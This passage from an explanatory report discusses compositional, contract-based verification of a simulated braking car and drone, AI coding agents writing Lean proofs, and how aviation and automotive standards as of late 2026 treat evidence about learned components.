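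The counts in the table also raise a doubt about the result. Perception failed in 5.4% of valid runs outside the guaranteed conditions. If it never failed inside them, the overall rate should have been about 3.6%, but it was 6.1% for the runs in the left-hand column. With this many runs, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. The simulated radar or laser may sometimes have broken the guarantees that the analysis assumed, or the two sets of runs may have differed in some other way. If the sensors did break their guarantees, the figure of 94.59% has no sound basis even for the simulated car.

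This matters because the improvement depends mainly on those guarantees. About five-sixths of the gain in the perception bound comes from counting the covered cases as successes, which raises the success rate, and the rest comes from the larger effective number of runs.

### A drone beside a wall

The drone study is a fairer comparison, because its baseline simulates the whole machine. In the study, a quadrotor flies along a wall in wind. It must stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor, but must move closer to either one when it is far away. It estimates its position in two ways, from satellite signals and from a system that combines camera images with motion-sensor readings.

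The assumed guarantees limit each estimate's error to 0.3 metres when satellite reception is good and the horizontal wind is at most 6 metres per second. Another assumption limits how far the drone's movement can depart from its commands when the crosswind and vertical wind are moderate. All these conditions hold in 53% of cases, and in those cases the proofs establish the claim without simulation.

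Neither analysis recorded a failure in eight hours. The baseline's 1,752 runs give a lower bound of 99.61% on the success rate. The compositional analysis ran 1,738 simulations, all in the 47% of cases not covered by proofs, which gives a lower bound of 99.60% for those cases and 99.81% overall. All of these bounds hold with 99.9% confidence. The proofs cut the upper bound on the failure rate roughly in half, from 0.39% to 0.19%, as expected from covering about half of the cases.

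Halving the rate leaves it far above what aviation requires. For failures that could destroy an airliner, regulators usually expect a rate below about one in a billion flight hours. Even if each short simulated run counted as a flight hour, showing a rate that low with the baseline method would take 6.9 billion runs without a failure, or about 3,600 years at the speed of this study. Proofs that cover 53% of cases reduce this to about 1,700 years. To do it in eight hours, the proofs would have to cover all but about one case in four million.

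Both studies also simulated their sensors, by adding artificial errors to the true distance or position from the simulator. The output of the braking car's machine-learning camera was the true distance plus a little random noise, so no neural network interpreted an image. The suppliers' guarantees stand in for specifications that real manufacturers might provide. Vin and colleagues describe both studies as somewhat simplified and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

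### What survives a change

If engineers retrain the braking car's camera network, they can keep the proofs about the controller and the median, the suppliers' guarantees and the figure for the brakes. They can also keep the result for the covered 35% of cases, which holds whatever the camera reports. But they have to repeat the eight hours of simulation, because those runs used the old network. The baseline would need the same eight hours, so keeping the other evidence saves no simulation time in this example.

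The saving is much larger when the controller changes. Engineers prove that the new controller satisfies the old contract and combine that proof with the existing perception bound, without running any simulations.

Strictly, they should also check that the new controller doesn't lead to situations where the sensors make larger errors. In the braking study, the errors depend on the weather and on the width of the vehicle ahead, so a new controller should make little difference to them.

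The drone loses more of its evidence because its 1,738 simulations all involve the whole machine. Changing any component invalidates all of them, and only the results for the covered 53% of cases can remain valid. The saving also shrinks if the retrained component no longer satisfies its contract, because engineers then have to loosen the contract and recheck every neighbouring component that relied on it.

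Frequent retraining also lowers confidence. A team that tests a new version every month at 99.9% confidence can be only about 98.8% confident that all 12 of the year's bounds are correct. If it also reuses its test scenes and keeps whichever version scores best, the stated confidence is no longer valid. Zheng and colleagues recommend giving contracts version numbers and updating them as the model, its training data and its operating conditions change. This would at least show which evidence belongs to which version.

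Engineers can also reuse results about a system's surroundings. In *Compositional and contract-based verification for autonomous driving on road networks* (2017), Liebenwein, Schwarting and colleagues verify stretches of road one at a time and join them with contracts. A developer can add a new road shape to the library without verifying the whole library again, and any driving controller that satisfies the controller contracts counts as safe. They demonstrate the method on parts of Manhattan's road network.

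### When a coding agent writes the proofs

Proofs used to take more work than other kinds of evidence. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the braking car's proofs by hand, but Claude Code wrote the drone's in minutes. Two projects aren't a controlled comparison, but the team's growing experience is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

If this holds more widely, the eight hours of simulation become the slow part, and it makes sense to try to prove every suitable contract before testing it. Engineers could also prove a controller safe again after each small revision. They could try several ways of dividing the system and keep the one that leaves the fewest cases to simulate, which would help with the long-standing problem of finding good splits.

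ScenicProver can translate only simple, loop-free code into Lean, so neither a person nor an agent can use it to prove much about a camera network. Even when an agent writes the proofs, someone still has to write the contracts, find out whether the supplier's radar really is accurate to 0.1 metres, and check that the simulator resembles the road. If an agent also writes the contracts, a person has to read them carefully, because any guarantee can be proved from assumptions that contradict each other.

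Making proofs easier to produce is of little use if an assessor rejects them because an AI wrote them. If developers rely on a tool's output without checking it, aviation authorities normally require them to *qualify* the tool, which means showing that it is reliable. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, writes in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators that AI tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". An agent whose proofs Lean checks seems to meet this condition, though the assessor would still have to trust Lean itself and the program that turns contracts into theorems.

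### How industries already approve parts

Avionics manufacturers have worked with separately accepted parts for about two decades. Many modern aircraft run several functions on shared computers, an arrangement called integrated modular avionics. A 2005 standard, DO-297, lets a supplier get a computing module or application accepted on its own and reuse the evidence on another aircraft. Accepting the assembled avionics and installing them in the aircraft are separate tasks, so accepting a module is only one part of approving the aircraft.

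ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, has a similar arrangement. A supplier can develop a *safety element out of context*, such as a microchip or a braking sensor, without knowing which car it will go into. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the car, and the carmaker has to check those assumptions before using the part. If an assumption is false, either the part or the car has to change, unless the carmaker can show that the difference is harmless. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, although engineers usually write the assumptions in ordinary language and check them by review.

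Aviation still certifies the whole aircraft, partly because the severity of a component's failure depends on the aircraft. A 3-metre error in TaxiNet's estimate might be harmless for a small aeroplane on a wide taxiway but put an airliner's wheels on the grass. Components also share power, cooling and physical space, so one can disturb another in ways that neither contract covers. Even if every contract is correct, the components' combined failure rate still has to be acceptable.

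Learned components also need to be checked after integration. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics supplier, note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that engineers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on the aircraft's limited hardware. Under the standard now in preparation, engineers must check that the converted network still behaves like the trained one, and they can do this only after integrating it into the surrounding system or software. If the hardware changes later, European guidance requires an analysis of which evidence still applies.

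### The rules for learned components in December 2026

Aviation regulators already accept formal proofs about components of ordinary software. DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software, and a 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some tests with formal analysis. In principle, developers could use DO-333 for TaxiNet's hand-written steering code.

The network fits these standards badly. They require engineers to trace each piece of code to a requirement, but no one can say which requirement a particular weight serves. Engineers must also measure how much of the program the tests exercise. As Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

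New rules are at different stages, and none of them makes a proof about a component sufficient for approval:

| Rule or standard | Status in early December 2026 | Formal evidence about a component |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's AI rules | Proposed | Can support an application, but its weight is undecided |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Draft | The component is the unit of assurance, and a proof could help meet an objective |
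| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | Can support the safety argument |
| UL 4600 | In use since 2020 | Can support a case for the whole product |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027 | Covers safety components sold separately, with no special status for proofs |

EASA published its first proposal for AI rules in November 2025. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments closed in March and that the agency had not responded to them as of September. The proposal sets general requirements for AI that assists people or cooperates with them, and a further proposal will apply these requirements to particular areas of aviation.

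If TaxiNet steered while a pilot supervised, it would probably count as cooperation. Without a pilot watching, it would be advanced automation, which is outside the first proposal. EASA (2026) covers advanced automation in a draft guidance paper, along with symbolic AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), and invited comments on the draft until 12 August.

In a joint project published in 2023, EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace found that formal methods can provide evidence for some certification objectives, including a neural network's stability, robustness and compliance with its intended behaviour. They demonstrated this on a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last, for use in maintenance on the ground, but concluded that the tools need to scale better. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal analysis of neural networks among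 the methods still being studied as ways to satisfy the rules.

A strong proof would not remove the current limit on how critical a learned component may be. Aviation assigns each component a level from A, for failures that could be catastrophic, to E, for failures with no effect on safety. EASA will initially accept no learned components at levels A or B. A developer cannot claim a lower level for a network just because it is part of a larger system, but a hazard analysis may justify one if the design, like Simplex, includes an independent monitor and a simple backup controller.

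*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a joint draft from the American organisation SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, is in many ways the standard that comes closest to compositional verification. It defines a "machine learning constituent", a set of models together with the processing of their data, which counts as one entity for assurance. The rest of the aircraft continues to follow the existing standards, and engineers must still analyse hazards for the system as a whole. The draft applies only up to level C, and only to models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and don't change afterwards.

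Its publication has been delayed repeatedly. EUROCAE once planned to publish it by the end of 2025, and the committee later aimed for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, now with a target date of 31 December 2026 and another meeting on 7 December.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thinks the draft standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants evidence about properties of the deployed system, including how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. A neural network verifier can prove a bound on that output change, at least for small networks and small input changes.

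Until the standard is finished, the FAA is handling applications one at a time. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show that a small neural network for recommending cruising altitudes complies with existing rules. The network is at level D and only advises the pilot. The evidence consisted of a description of the network and its operating conditions, details of the training data and process, and test results. The agreement covers several FAA standards for individual pieces of equipment. A learned component can therefore already gain some recognition separately from any particular aircraft, but only in a role where a mistake has minor consequences.

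Road vehicles have more published guidance. ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262 for AI and calls for an argument, backed by evidence, that the AI system is safe enough for its role. UL 4600 calls for an assurance case for a whole autonomous product, such as a self-driving car. Neither requires formal proof. A developer could use ScenicProver's tree of evidence in either kind of argument, but would have to add what the tool leaves out, such as reasons to believe that the simulated rain resembles real rain.

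Factory robots and other machines sold in the EU will come under the Machinery Regulation from January 2027. It treats a safety component sold separately as a product in its own right, and it requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a June 2026 law exempted machinery from direct application of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission may instead add requirements for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation. Until it does, robot manufacturers can't know what evidence about learned components they will have to provide under those requirements.
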